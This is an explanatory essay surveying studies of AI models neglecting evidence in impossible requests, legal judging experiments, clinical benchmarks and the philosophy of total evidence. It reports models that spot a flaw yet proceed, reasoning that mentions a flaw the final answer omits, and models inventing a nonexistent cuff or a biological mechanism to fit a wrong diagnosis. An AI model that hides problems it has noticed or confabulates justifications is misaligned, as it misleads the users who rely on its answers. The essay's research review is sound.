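MixRea's models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still fail related tests in which the problem lies in the user's own request. Wu, Xue and colleagues named their paper, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), after a popular example. A user wants to wash a car and asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking because the car wash is so close, even though the car has to get there too. The researchers wrote 1,145 requests that hid an impossible step, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among numbers and practical details. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the problem and declined to go along with it in 54.8% of cases, the best result among 12 models. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%.

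These failure rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers kept requests that a strong model had already failed. Opus 4.7 pointed out the problem but went ahead with the impossible request anyway in 13.5% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 21.7%. When Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the same facts without the original task, more than 90% of the answers were correct. The models had the relevant knowledge but did not act on it.

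An earlier study, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), measured how much the wording matters when the evidence is in a picture. It paired images with flawed requests, such as to put away "the computer" when there are several on the desk. OpenAI's o3 pointed out the flaw in 31% of its answers, but when asked directly about that kind of flaw, it answered correctly 83% of the time. When o3 had to ask the user a question before doing anything else, 95% of its questions were about the flaw. Allowing o3 to ask a question without requiring it hardly helped, because it asked one in only 14% of cases.

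GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned the flaw in 41% of cases, but its final answer did so in only 18%. This is good evidence that a model can leave out a problem it has already identified. The 83% and 95% are harder to interpret because all the requests were flawed. A model that questioned every request would have scored very well, but it would also ask real users needless questions about sensible requests.

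Some models miss a hazard even when the instruction is about safety. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked three models with up to 32 billion weights whether an image and a request were safe together. One image showed a detergent pod on a child's saucer. The models wrongly approved 78 of 180 unsafe combinations. In 61 of those cases, the same model correctly answered a yes-or-no question about the hazard, such as whether the object was a detergent pod. That figure may overstate how often the models had detected the hazard, because the question names it and a guess is right half the time.

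The researchers compared pairs of images that differed only in the hazard and traced where its influence faded. When the network missed a hazard, too little information had passed from the activations representing the image to those representing the words after it. Strengthening that connection recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards, while the best of four other methods recovered 18.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) also used the car-wash question to measure more exactly how much weight models give to the neglected fact. It recorded the probabilities that seven open models gave to walking and driving at different distances, and compared them with the probabilities for a trip to a coffee shop, for which walking is fine. If a model fully accounted for the need to bring the car, its preference for driving would be the same at any distance. Instead, all seven models shifted from walking to driving as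 the distance grew, in much the same pattern as for the coffee shop. The need for the car lowered the odds of walking by a roughly constant factor, about 7 for the least affected model. The models treated the requirement as one more reason to drive, and weighed it against convenience. At 100 metres, six of the seven still preferred walking for every wording of the question. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving for every wording, but its preference also weakened as the car wash got closer.

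## People and models deciding the same cases

The car-wash question has an answer that almost everyone accepts, so a model that recommends walking has plainly overlooked something. Judges and doctors often have to decide without such an answer, so when a model disagrees with them, the disagreement alone doesn't show whether the model or the person overlooked relevant evidence.

If people and models decide differently in a matched-input comparison, the reason can't be that the people had more information or were answering a different question. The difference could still be due to chance, since a judge who sends a burglar to prison for two years might have chosen three on a different day. Researchers therefore also need many decisions from both the people and the models.

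A researcher can then change one fact, such as whether the burglar apologised in court, and measure

effect of the fact = average decision with it − average decision without it.

If the apology shortens the judges' average sentence by eight months but doesn't change the model's, the model's output is insensitive to the apology. This insensitivity is neglect if apologies should count, but if the law excludes them, the eight months measure the judges' bias. The experiment's results are the same in both cases, so deciding whether the judges or the model erred requires another standard, such as a clear rule or a later outcome.

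### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn. The case came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that committed atrocities against civilians, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards those crimes.

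Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some judges received an earlier appeal decision that did not require specific direction, which supports affirming the conviction, while others received one that did, which supports reversing it. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Spamann and Klöhn regarded these differences between the defendants as irrelevant to the legal question. They later ran the same experiment with 91 law students.

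Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. Their published comparisons imply these rates of affirming the conviction:

| Defendant | Precedent supports | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Affirming | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic | Affirming | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 72% | 88% | 61% |

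Switching from the sympathetic to the unsympathetic defendant raised the judges' overall rate from 56% to 93%. It lowered GPT-4o's from 90% to 84%, a difference that could be due to chance. Switching to the precedent for reversal lowered GPT-4o's rate by 22 percentage points and the students' by 32, while the judges' rate went up.

Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning it follows legal rules and disregards everything else. The judges look more like realists, who also respond to morality, policy or sympathy. The formalist label fits GPT-4o only loosely, since it affirmed 76% of convictions when the precedent favored reversal. Those decisions were not necessarily mistakes, because the precedent was persuasive and not binding.

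The headline overstates the evidence about the judges. Their sympathy effect comes almost entirely from the first two rows, and the percentages imply that these rows contain ten and seven judges. If three of the ten had voted differently, the overall effect would have been about half as large. The two portraits also differ in nationality, so the judges may have been responding to more than remorse.

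The inputs also differed. The trial judgment ran to about 164,000 words, too long for GPT-4o, so the model worked from a summary it had written. The judges had the full text but only an hour for the whole case. Reading the judgment alone would take about eleven hours at 250 words a minute.

Posner and Saran tested four newer models that could take the full documents, each at two settings for output randomness. Three of the eight tests showed a sympathy effect like the judges', one showed the reverse, and four showed none. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's summaries had left out the subtle cues about the defendant. But those cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word, so the summaries are a poor explanation for its results.

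In twelve of their fourteen further tests, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges', though not necessarily similar to either. Gemini 3 Pro's rates, for example, differed from the students' by 33 points on average and from the judges' by about 60.

### Asking GPT-4o to judge like a person

Posner and Saran tried several prompts to test whether GPT-4o had learned how sympathy affects judges but hadn't used that information in its own decisions. They first asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote. It predicted 18 votes to affirm in three versions of the case and 17 in the fourth, so the prediction hardly depended on the defendant or even the precedent.

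Next, the researchers told GPT-4o that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too. Its opinions now often mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work, but only to dismiss it. Sympathy still had no significant effect on its decisions, and the effect of precedent disappeared. A model can therefore mention a fact in its reasons while its decisions remain insensitive to it, so checking for neglect by reading explanations can miss it.

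When told to reason as a legal realist, GPT-4o still affirmed Horvat's conviction every time and used moral and policy arguments to defend the rule. Yet it predicted that five fictional judges from a classic article by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller would disagree about Horvat's case, with two voting to reverse the conviction, two voting to affirm it and one not deciding.

GPT-4o showed a measurable sympathy effect under only one prompt, which asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar. It was then more likely to call the conviction correct if the defendant was sympathetic. Posner and Saran count this as a step towards human judging, but the human judges had tended to favour the sympathetic defendant.

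They suspect that GPT-4o learned the "official story" of judging from its training texts. No judge or student in the experiment mentioned sympathy when explaining a decision. A model that learns to predict published opinions would learn the reasons judges give, which may not include everything that influenced them. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. It also fits the newer models less well, since they presumably learned from similar texts, yet some responded to sympathy.

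### A car crash and a cap on damages

Federal judges rarely hear war crimes appeals. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) uses a more ordinary case, from an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges. A passenger is badly hurt in a crash while her friend is driving, and her damages for pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life come to $750,000. In the experiment, Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law has no cap. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

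The answer depends on where the case is heard. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard, which favours the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both friends lived. They varied the court, the location of the accident and which of the two friends was more sympathetic. The friends always lived in the state where the accident had not happened.

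GPT-5 received the same materials as the judges, in full. It chose the law that the researchers had defined as correct in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. (The 200 runs were 25 repetitions of eight versions of one case, so they say little about other kinds of dispute.) The published differences imply the following rates for the judges:

| Court | Correct law | Plaintiff more sympathetic | Defendant more sympathetic |
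|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | No cap | 100% | 75% |
| Wyoming | Cap | 33% | 100% |
| South Dakota | No cap | 54% | 75% |
| South Dakota | Cap | 18% | 33% |

The judges seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, although it was the correct law in 46%. The materials described the passenger's injuries in gruesome detail, and the cap would have cut her compensation by two-thirds.

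Posner and Saran conclude that sympathy for either party swayed neither GPT-5 nor the judges. Their data support this well for GPT-5 but not for the judges. The judges applied the cap about 21 percentage points more often when the defendant was the sympathetic party, as expected if sympathy influenced them, with a 95% interval from −9 to 52 points. An effect as large as the one in the war crimes case is well within that range, so the two experiments' results for judges are compatible.

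Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one correct answer, so the judges may not have been wrong. Under the standard, courts must consider where the injury and the conduct occurred, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. One judge thought that the shared home state mattered little when the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all in Kansas. That judge may have considered more of the relevant evidence than a colleague who considered only the shared home state.

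Wyoming's rule leaves much less room for such reasoning. With the four versions weighted equally, judges chose the correct law 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and 45% under South Dakota's. The gap between GPT-5 and the judges therefore falls to 23 points where the law is clearest. Some of the remaining gap may be due to simple mistakes by the judges, who had 50 minutes and in some cases were confused about where the plaintiff lived.

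The other models' results show that a total score reveals little about how a model decides cases. GPT-4.1 was correct 50% of the time, almost the same as the judges, but it always applied the law of the friends' home state. It was therefore right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. It ignored which court was hearing the case, which determines the correct answer in Wyoming, and this is neglect of relevant evidence on any view of judging. Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o tended to avoid the cap, as the judges did. The strongest models tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, showed no such tendency.

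### Law without justice, and justice without law

In these experiments the models were told to decide as judges, which might itself discourage them from considering fairness. Katz and Zamir (2026) varied this instruction in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. In the cases, a legal rule conflicted with the fair result.

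Katz and Zamir found that people balance legal rules against justice when deciding cases, but the models did not. The models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to do justice. The two considerations would conflict if, for example, a claim for a benefit had to arrive within 30 days and a widow's arrived on day 31 because she was in hospital. The rule requires rejecting her claim, but most people would feel some pull towards accepting it.

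The models could recognise unfairness, since they responded to justice when the instruction named it, just as most of the models in Shin's study reported the collapsed lung when asked for all findings. But rewording the instruction is a less satisfactory remedy here. A reworded radiology request adds the missing finding and can still get the nodule reported, whereas telling these models to do justice made them stop applying the law.

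Other changes to the prompt had modest effects. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected people but made little difference to the models. Prompting the models to consider a party's sympathetic circumstances, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, though still far more rigid than people. In a related experiment on contracts, described in Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, people sometimes gave up their rights or shared a loss when the other party faced real hardship, whereas GPT-4o almost never shared a loss.

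*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments in which at least some language models responded to both a rule's text and its purpose, as people do. A person's story may also influence a model. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models on the "virtuous victim effect", a tendency to see victims of wrongdoing as morally better people, and found that the effect was larger in the models than in people.

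Models also disagree with each other. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* argues that a firm or court selecting a model is choosing among competing philosophies of contract, and recommends checking important advice with several systems. Whether fairness affects a decision depends on both the model and the prompt, so a result for one combination may not hold for another.

### Consistency and the order of evidence

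Katz and Zamir also found that models' decisions varied much less than people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) treats lower variation as a strong point in the models' favour. The study gave GPT, Gemini and Claude two fictional cases, involving rape and violence, that 123 retired judges had also sentenced. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were.

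The researchers call this accuracy, though they acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence. They argue that a model that beats the judges on this measure is closer to "any plausible ground truth". That doesn't follow, as an invented example shows. If half the judges choose four years and half choose eight, the average is six and every judge is two years from it. A model that always chooses five is one year from it. But if eight years is the right sentence, the model is off by three years and the judges by two on average.

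Low variation is an advantage when people differ for no good reason, but a model that ignored every mitigating circumstance would also be very consistent. Two cases are not enough to tell whether the model is avoiding arbitrary differences or ignoring relevant facts. The researchers would need to vary a relevant fact, such as whether the defendant had been threatened into taking part, and check whether the sentence changed.

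A model can also give consistent answers across repeated runs and still be swayed by irrelevant influences. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with a section of incriminating evidence and a section of exonerating evidence. In the original experiment, judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople rated the defendant as more likely to be guilty when the incriminating section came last. GPT-4o's ratings also depended strongly on the order, and GPT-5.2's did to a lesser degree. Prompts that stressed legal expertise, careful thought or explicit justification did not reliably remove the effect.

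The order of the sections is not evidence of guilt, so this effect is a fault in both people and models. Because of it, the formalism results don't show that GPT-4o responded only to legally relevant information, even though a defendant's remorse did not change its decisions.

### Whether sympathy should count

The disagreement over sympathy is harder to resolve. Remorse often matters in sentencing because it bears on how much punishment the person deserves. But the war crimes appeal was about the legal definition of aiding and abetting, and Horvat's work for reconciliation has no obvious bearing on that. On this view, the judges let an irrelevant fact affect a conviction, and GPT-4o was right to ignore it.

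Posner and Saran raise a possible exception. A judge might take remorse as a sign that the defendant had not intended to assist the crimes, which would make it weak evidence about guilt. They also present a broader realist defence, that judges depart from rules when following them would be unjust, and that this flexibility helps keep the law acceptable to the public. The experiment cannot show whether the judges reversed Horvat's conviction for either of these reasons or because they liked him better than Vuković, since their written opinions would look the same in each case.

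Posner and Saran think GPT-4o was the worse judge mainly because it decided much as the students did, and few people would prefer students to experienced judges. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked the audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

This argument is weaker than it sounds, because judges may be better than students overall without being better in every way they differ. Experience could teach a judge when a rule will cause injustice, but it could also make a judge more willing to act on a dislike. The judges in this experiment were also more likely to affirm when precedent favoured reversal, which is hard to attribute to better judgment.

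Ori Katz proposes, in a research programme at Bar-Ilan, to assess AI legal decisions for accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness. The same measurement can show either sensitivity or bias. If a model's decision changes when the defendant shows remorse, that is sensitivity if remorse is relevant and bias if it is not. Before testing a model, a court has to decide which factors are relevant to each kind of decision, and people who disagree about what judges are for will decide this differently.

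### Medical questions with a decisive fact

In medicine, a case can sometimes be written so that the relevance of a fact is beyond dispute. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents mARC-QA, a test of 100 multiple-choice questions of this kind. Each question suggests a familiar medical response but includes a fact that makes that response wrong.

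In one question, a patient who takes blood thinners has become less alert. Blood thinners raise the risk of bleeding in the brain, so doctors would usually scan the head. But this patient has anencephaly and, in the question, no brain. A brain bleed is impossible, and the correct answer is to obtain more information. Choosing the scan anyway is an example of what psychologists call the Einstellung effect, in which a method that usually works stops a person from seeing that it won't work here. The missing brain is a broken-leg cue, except that it is already in the model's input.

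Five physicians averaged 66%. The four best models, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1, scored between 48% and 52%. In answer to a question about measuring blood pressure on an amputated limb, o1 suggested using the patient's forehead, with a special cuff that does not exist.

Newer models have closed this gap. Several of the same researchers repeated the test in Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75%, and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 Fast also performed about as well as the physicians. There were only five physicians, and their average score has a 95% interval of 55% to 75%, so the test cannot show that the best model was better. The physicians had two hours for 100 questions, or 72 seconds per question, which may have encouraged the habits that the questions exploit.

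Shidara and colleagues looked separately at the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 was reliably right on 55% of these and reliably wrong on 25%, but choosing questions by the physicians' mistakes favours the models. DeepSeek-R1's scores in the 2025 test are more informative. It averaged 51% on these 20 questions and 52% on all 100, so the questions that were hard for physicians were apparently no harder than usual for this model. If that holds more widely, people and models overlook different facts, and each could catch some of the other's mistakes.

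A wrong answer also doesn't show how the model handled the decisive fact. *MedEinst* (2026) examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and QwQ-32B when they fell into similar traps. Sometimes the models never mentioned the key evidence, and sometimes they mentioned it but kept the most likely diagnosis without checking whether the evidence ruled it out. More advanced models such as GPT-5 could also invent a biological mechanism to make the contrary evidence fit the wrong diagnosis. Telling such a model to read the case more carefully would probably not help, since it has already discussed the fact that should have changed its answer.

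### How far a new fact should shift a diagnosis

Most medical evidence makes a diagnosis only somewhat more or less likely, and a good doctor adjusts their estimate by about the right amount. Medical schools test this skill with script concordance tests. A question might describe a patient with chest pain, propose a blood clot in the lung, and then add that the patient's leg has been in plaster for three weeks. The student rates how this changes the likelihood of a clot, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

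The score on a script concordance test reflects agreement with a panel of experts rather than with an ordinary answer key (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008, *Script Concordance Tests*). If six of ten experts answer +1, three answer +2 and one answers 0, the usual scoring gives full credit for +1, 3/6 = 0.5 for +2, and 1/6 for 0.

McCoy and colleagues gave language models 750 such questions from ten international collections. *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* describes this benchmark, and the PC Med Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises it. The models often did worse than senior residents, doctors in the later years of specialist training. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes this to overconfidence. According to ICT&health's *AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, McCoy concluded that advanced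 models often fail to update when a patient's information changes, and that they give too much weight to trivial details. Some methods of tuning models to be more helpful made the overconfidence worse.

The total score does not separate neglect, which is failing to update, from the opposite fault of overrating trivial details. It can also penalise a model that responds to every fact in the right direction. In the example, a model that answers +2 has taken account of the plaster cast, but it loses half the credit because most of the experts were more cautious. It would lose that credit even if later data showed that +2 was right. To measure neglect, researchers would count how often a model answers 0 when the experts agree that the fact matters.

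The test therefore has the same weakness as the sentencing study, since both treat the typical expert as correct. But models were closer to the experts in the sentencing study and further from them in this test. A sentence is a single number that a model can place near the middle of the judges' range. Updating a diagnosis requires responding to each new fact, which is closer to what a test for neglected evidence needs to measure.

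### Models that read the whole record

Models do better when they are given the complete case. epocrates, a medical reference service, describes a 2026 study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 consistently outperformed physicians on difficult diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases. On 143 cases from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one 78.3% of the time and placed it first 52% of the time. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) identifies the version tested as o1-preview. OpenAI released it in 2024, so today's models are several generations ahead.

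NEJM Journal Watch describes a comparison in which Google's medical model AMIE and board-certified clinicians worked on more than 300 cases from the same series. The clinicians had the history of the patient's present illness and the test results, while AMIE had only the history. AMIE was still better at listing the correct diagnosis than clinicians working without assistance.

This does not show that the clinicians neglected the test results, because they may have used them and still known less than AMIE about the rare diseases that such journals tend to publish. Accuracy measures how good the final answer is, and wide knowledge can make up for poor use of the evidence. To find out whether the clinicians used the results, the researchers would have to remove or change them and see whether the clinicians' lists changed.

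Published cases are also easier because somebody who knew the diagnosis has usually decided which facts to include. The tribunal summaries have the same problem. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a report by Mass General Brigham, describes a study of 21 models that followed cases through several stages of diagnosis. The models became more accurate as the information became more complete, but did worse at listing possible diagnoses when information was lacking. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) attributes the study, published in April, to Arya Rao and colleagues. So a model may make excellent use of a full record and still guide a doctor poorly when a patient has just arrived and the doctor has to decide what to ask next.

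### Evidence that physicians neglect

Patient outcomes can resolve the difficulty over standards, because they can show that a doctor's judgment was wrong even when every colleague would have agreed with it. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer used outcomes in *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022) to study how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack. They trained a model to estimate each patient's risk and looked for patients whom doctors had treated differently than the estimate implied.

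The doctors had information the model lacked because they could see and question the patients, much like the doctors who knew more about bleeding patients than the nine recorded facts. But the patients' outcomes suggest that this information did not justify departing from the model. Doctors tested many people whom the model rated as low risk, and these patients did not benefit. They also left untested many people whom the model rated as high risk, and these patients went on to suffer serious heart problems, including deaths. If the doctors had spotted reassuring signs that were missing from the record, the untested patients should have done well.

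Mullainathan and Obermeyer checked this with a natural experiment. Staff on some shifts order more tests than staff on others, and which shift a patient arrives on is largely a matter of luck. Comparing these shifts supported the same conclusions. Financial incentives do not easily explain the pattern, because a hospital that earns money from tests has a reason to test too many people, but not to miss the ones at greatest risk.

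The researchers also have suggestive evidence about what went wrong. Doctors seem to use too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to symptoms that stand out or fit the stereotype of a heart attack, especially chest pain. Chest pain is relevant evidence, but doctors seem to rely on it so heavily that less obvious signs of risk hardly affect their decisions, much as the collapsed-lung detector relied on the drainage tube.

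## Whether a sound judgment must use all the evidence

The emergency doctors who relied so heavily on chest pain could also see other signs of risk. Their case seems to suggest that a good judgment uses all the available evidence, a general principle called the requirement of total evidence. A strong mathematical argument supports this principle, but real decisions often do not meet the argument's conditions.

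### Carnap's requirement

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wrote in a 1947 article, and again in his 1950 book *Logical Foundations of Probability*, that anyone who estimates the probability of a hypothesis should take into account all the relevant evidence they have. His example is a judge who estimates how likely a defendant is to be guilty but disregards some of the relevant facts they know. Sikorski and Gebharter (2025), in *The Criminalist's Paradox as a Counterexample to the Principle of Total Evidence*, quote his verdict that "everybody would regard such a procedure as wrong".

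Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, writes the principle as

P_actual(H) = P(H | E),

where H is the hypothesis, E is all the relevant evidence a person has, and P_actual is the probability they should act on. Suppose it rains on 20% of days where you live, but your barometer has just fallen, and after a fall the chance of rain is 95%. Then

P(rain) = 0.20 and P(rain | barometer fell) = 0.95.

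These statements are consistent because one is about all days and the other is about days after a fall. The axioms of probability don't determine which number you should use when you pack for tomorrow.

Hempel (1962) gives a more troubling case in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*. Almost all streptococcal infections clear up quickly with penicillin, so John Jones, who has taken it, should recover quickly. But we can also put Jones in a contrived group made up of everyone with exactly his height, age, weight and blood pressure, plus all the patients whom penicillin failed to cure quickly. Almost nobody in this group recovers quickly, so Jones should not either. Both arguments have true premises, yet their conclusions conflict. Hempel concluded that the formal theory of probability is not at fault, since the conflict appears only when people apply the theory to actual events.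 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap similarly placed the requirement to use all the evidence in the methodology of induction, which concerns how to use inductive logic.

Some philosophers think probability theory does impose the requirement on anyone whose probabilities are degrees of belief. Schurz attributes this view to a 1960 article by Hempel and to Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*. If you are certain that the barometer fell, then

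P(rain) = P(rain | fell) × 1 + P(rain | did not fall) × 0 = 0.95,

and you can't consistently stay at 20%. Schurz accepts the algebra but doubts that it is enough. People usually estimate a chance by recalling a few facts that seem relevant, and the algebra gives them no reason to search their memory for more. Someone who wants good weather could also restore consistency by becoming less sure that the barometer fell. A model's probabilities can likewise be perfectly consistent even though its input leaves out the barometer.

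### Why free evidence is worth having

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer the probability based on more evidence. Suppose a horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey is riding it, and another given everything known about the race. If both are correct, why bet using the second? *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that the statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a proof that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

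Suppose 20 of every 100 patients with a certain cough have an illness. Treating a sick patient gains 10 units of health, and treating a healthy one loses 4 through side effects. Leaving a patient untreated counts as 0. Treating all 100 would yield 20 × 10 − 80 × 4 = −120, or −1.2 per patient, so without more evidence it is best to treat nobody.

Now a free test arrives. It detects 90% of the sick and gives a false alarm for 10% of the healthy.

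| Result | Sick | Healthy | Total value of treating | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 18 | 8 | 180 − 32 = 148 | Treat |
| Negative | 2 | 72 | 20 − 288 = −268 | Leave alone |

Treating only the patients who test positive yields 148, or 1.48 per patient, compared with 0 before.

The general proof has the same structure. Let V(a, e) be the value of option a in the cases with test result e, weighted by how often they occur. Without the test, the doctor has to choose one option for everybody, so the best available value is the maximum over a of Σₑ V(a, e). With the test, the doctor can choose the best option for each result, which gives Σₑ maxₐ V(a, e). For every result, the best option is at least as good as whatever the doctor would have chosen for everybody. Therefore

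Σₑ maxₐ V(a, e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ V(a, e).

In the example, this is 1.48 + 0 on the left, and the larger of 1.48 − 2.68 and 0 on the right.

A test has no value for a decision if no result would change the choice. Treatment is worthwhile only if the chance of illness is above 4/14, or about 29%. A weaker test might detect 60% of the sick but also give false alarms for 40% of the healthy. Among 100 patients, 20 of whom are sick, it would be positive for 12 sick patients and 32 healthy ones. A positive result would raise the chance of illness from 20% to 27%, which is still too low to justify treatment, so the test is relevant to the illness but has no value for this decision.

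The theorem is also about averages. The good test leads doctors to treat eight healthy people whom they would otherwise have left alone.

Good's proof is about whether to gather new evidence, but Carnap's requirement applies to evidence a person already has. Good replied that existing evidence can be treated as a record, and that consulting the record is another observation, worth making if it takes almost no time or money. In a hospital, this argument applies to reading a blood result already in the patient's file, but not to ordering another scan.

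### When extra evidence makes a decision worse

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow write that the proof assumes looking at the evidence is free and does not affect anything the outcome depends on. They say it also assumes that the decision-maker always picks the option with the highest expected value and, after learning e, changes the probability of each hypothesis h to exactly P(h | e).

The simplest exception is evidence whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits. If the good test's drawbacks came to 2 units per patient, using it would yield −0.52 on average, and the doctor should do without it. These drawbacks may include delay, radiation or lost privacy as well as expense.

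Free evidence can also harm someone who gives it too much weight. A doctor who treats every patient who tests positive on the weaker test gains 120 and loses 128 per 100 patients, which is slightly worse than never seeing the results. The professor's friend made the same mistake by giving tiredness as much weight as a broken leg.

Ahmed and Salow argue that even a perfect reasoner can do worse by looking at evidence. In their example, a clock has no markings and one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows the hand's position to three directions, the true one and its two neighbours. You can pay 60 cents for a bet that wins $1 if the number is odd, or the same for even. Before looking, neither bet is worth buying. If the hand is at 52, a glance leaves 51, 52 and 53. Two of those are odd, so you buy the odd bet and lose. A glance misleads you in this way wherever the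 hand points. You can't work out that the middle number is the right one, because you can't tell exactly which three directions the glance has left open. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute this account of what a glance reveals. The example is a real problem for the claim that the theorem is obvious, but it is a poor reason to ignore ordinary evidence such as a blood test.

Lack of data is a much more common difficulty. The proof takes P(h | e) as given, but a hospital has to estimate it. Suppose 20% of a large group of patients have an illness, but the true rate is 25% among those who share some further fact. The hospital has 1,000 past records for the large group and only 10 for the small one. Using the 20% figure for a patient in the small group gives a typical error of about 5 percentage points, nearly all of it from ignoring the further fact. An estimate from the 10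 records has a typical error of about 14 points, because one sick patient more or less changes it by 10. The hospital would need about 70 records for the small group before the more specific estimate became more accurate.

For the same reason, a simple rule can predict better from fewer cues. In an ordinary linear model, estimating the weight of one more cue adds roughly σ²/n to the average squared error, where n is the number of past cases and σ² is the variation that the cues cannot explain. If σ² = 0.16 and n = 200, each cue adds 0.0008. Fifty weak cues that would each reduce the error by 0.0005 if their weights were known exactly would together reduce it by 0.025, but estimating their weights would add 0.040. The model therefore predicts better without them, although every one is relevant. With 1,000 cases, estimating the weights adds only 0.008, so including the cues improves the predictions.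 Fixing the weights in advance also avoids this added error. Burgess's parole score counted every factor equally, so he had no separate weights to estimate.

None of this refutes Good, because a statistician could blend the two estimates for the small group, giving the 10 records a little weight, and would usually do better than with either alone. Scarce data is a reason to give a fact less weight, and leaving the fact out is a simple approximation to that. Suppes observes that researchers often use such approximations, discarding some experimental data because a full analysis would be too unwieldy.

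### The reference class problem

A life insurer wants to know the chance that Alice will die within a year. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, point out that nobody can measure this chance directly, because Alice will either die or survive. The insurer can only measure how often people like her die. It might group her with other 65-year-old women who have a history of high blood pressure, but it could also consider her weight, job, marital status and vaccination history. Each combination of these facts defines a different group, or reference class, and death rates differ between groups. The problem of choosing which group to use is called the reference class problem.

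The requirement of total evidence sometimes solves this problem. In an example from Suppes, a man called Jones belongs to two groups, people aged 50 to 60 and people aged 55 to 65, and the chance of living another fifteen years is lower in the second. Together, the two age ranges place him between 55 and 60, so the insurer should use the rate for that group. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach generalised this into a rule to use the narrowest relevant class, and Schurz shows that the rule is equivalent to total evidence for predictions about a single case. But the narrowest class for Alice contains only Alice, and the insurer would have too few people to estimate a rate long before narrowing the class that far.

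Developers often try to show that a score is trustworthy by checking that it is calibrated within groups. Among people who score 0.3, for example, 30% of the men and 30% of the women should have the predicted outcome. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues against the common view that a score calibrated in this way means the same thing for everyone. Suppose a third of both the men and the women who score 0.3 are smokers, and the outcome occurs in 50% of those smokers and 20% of the non-smokers. The score is calibrated for each sex, since (50 + 20 + 20)/3 = 30, but it is wrong for smokers and for non-smokers. Checking more groups helps only up to a point because, as Hu notes, any imperfect model fails on some group, such as the people it got wrong.

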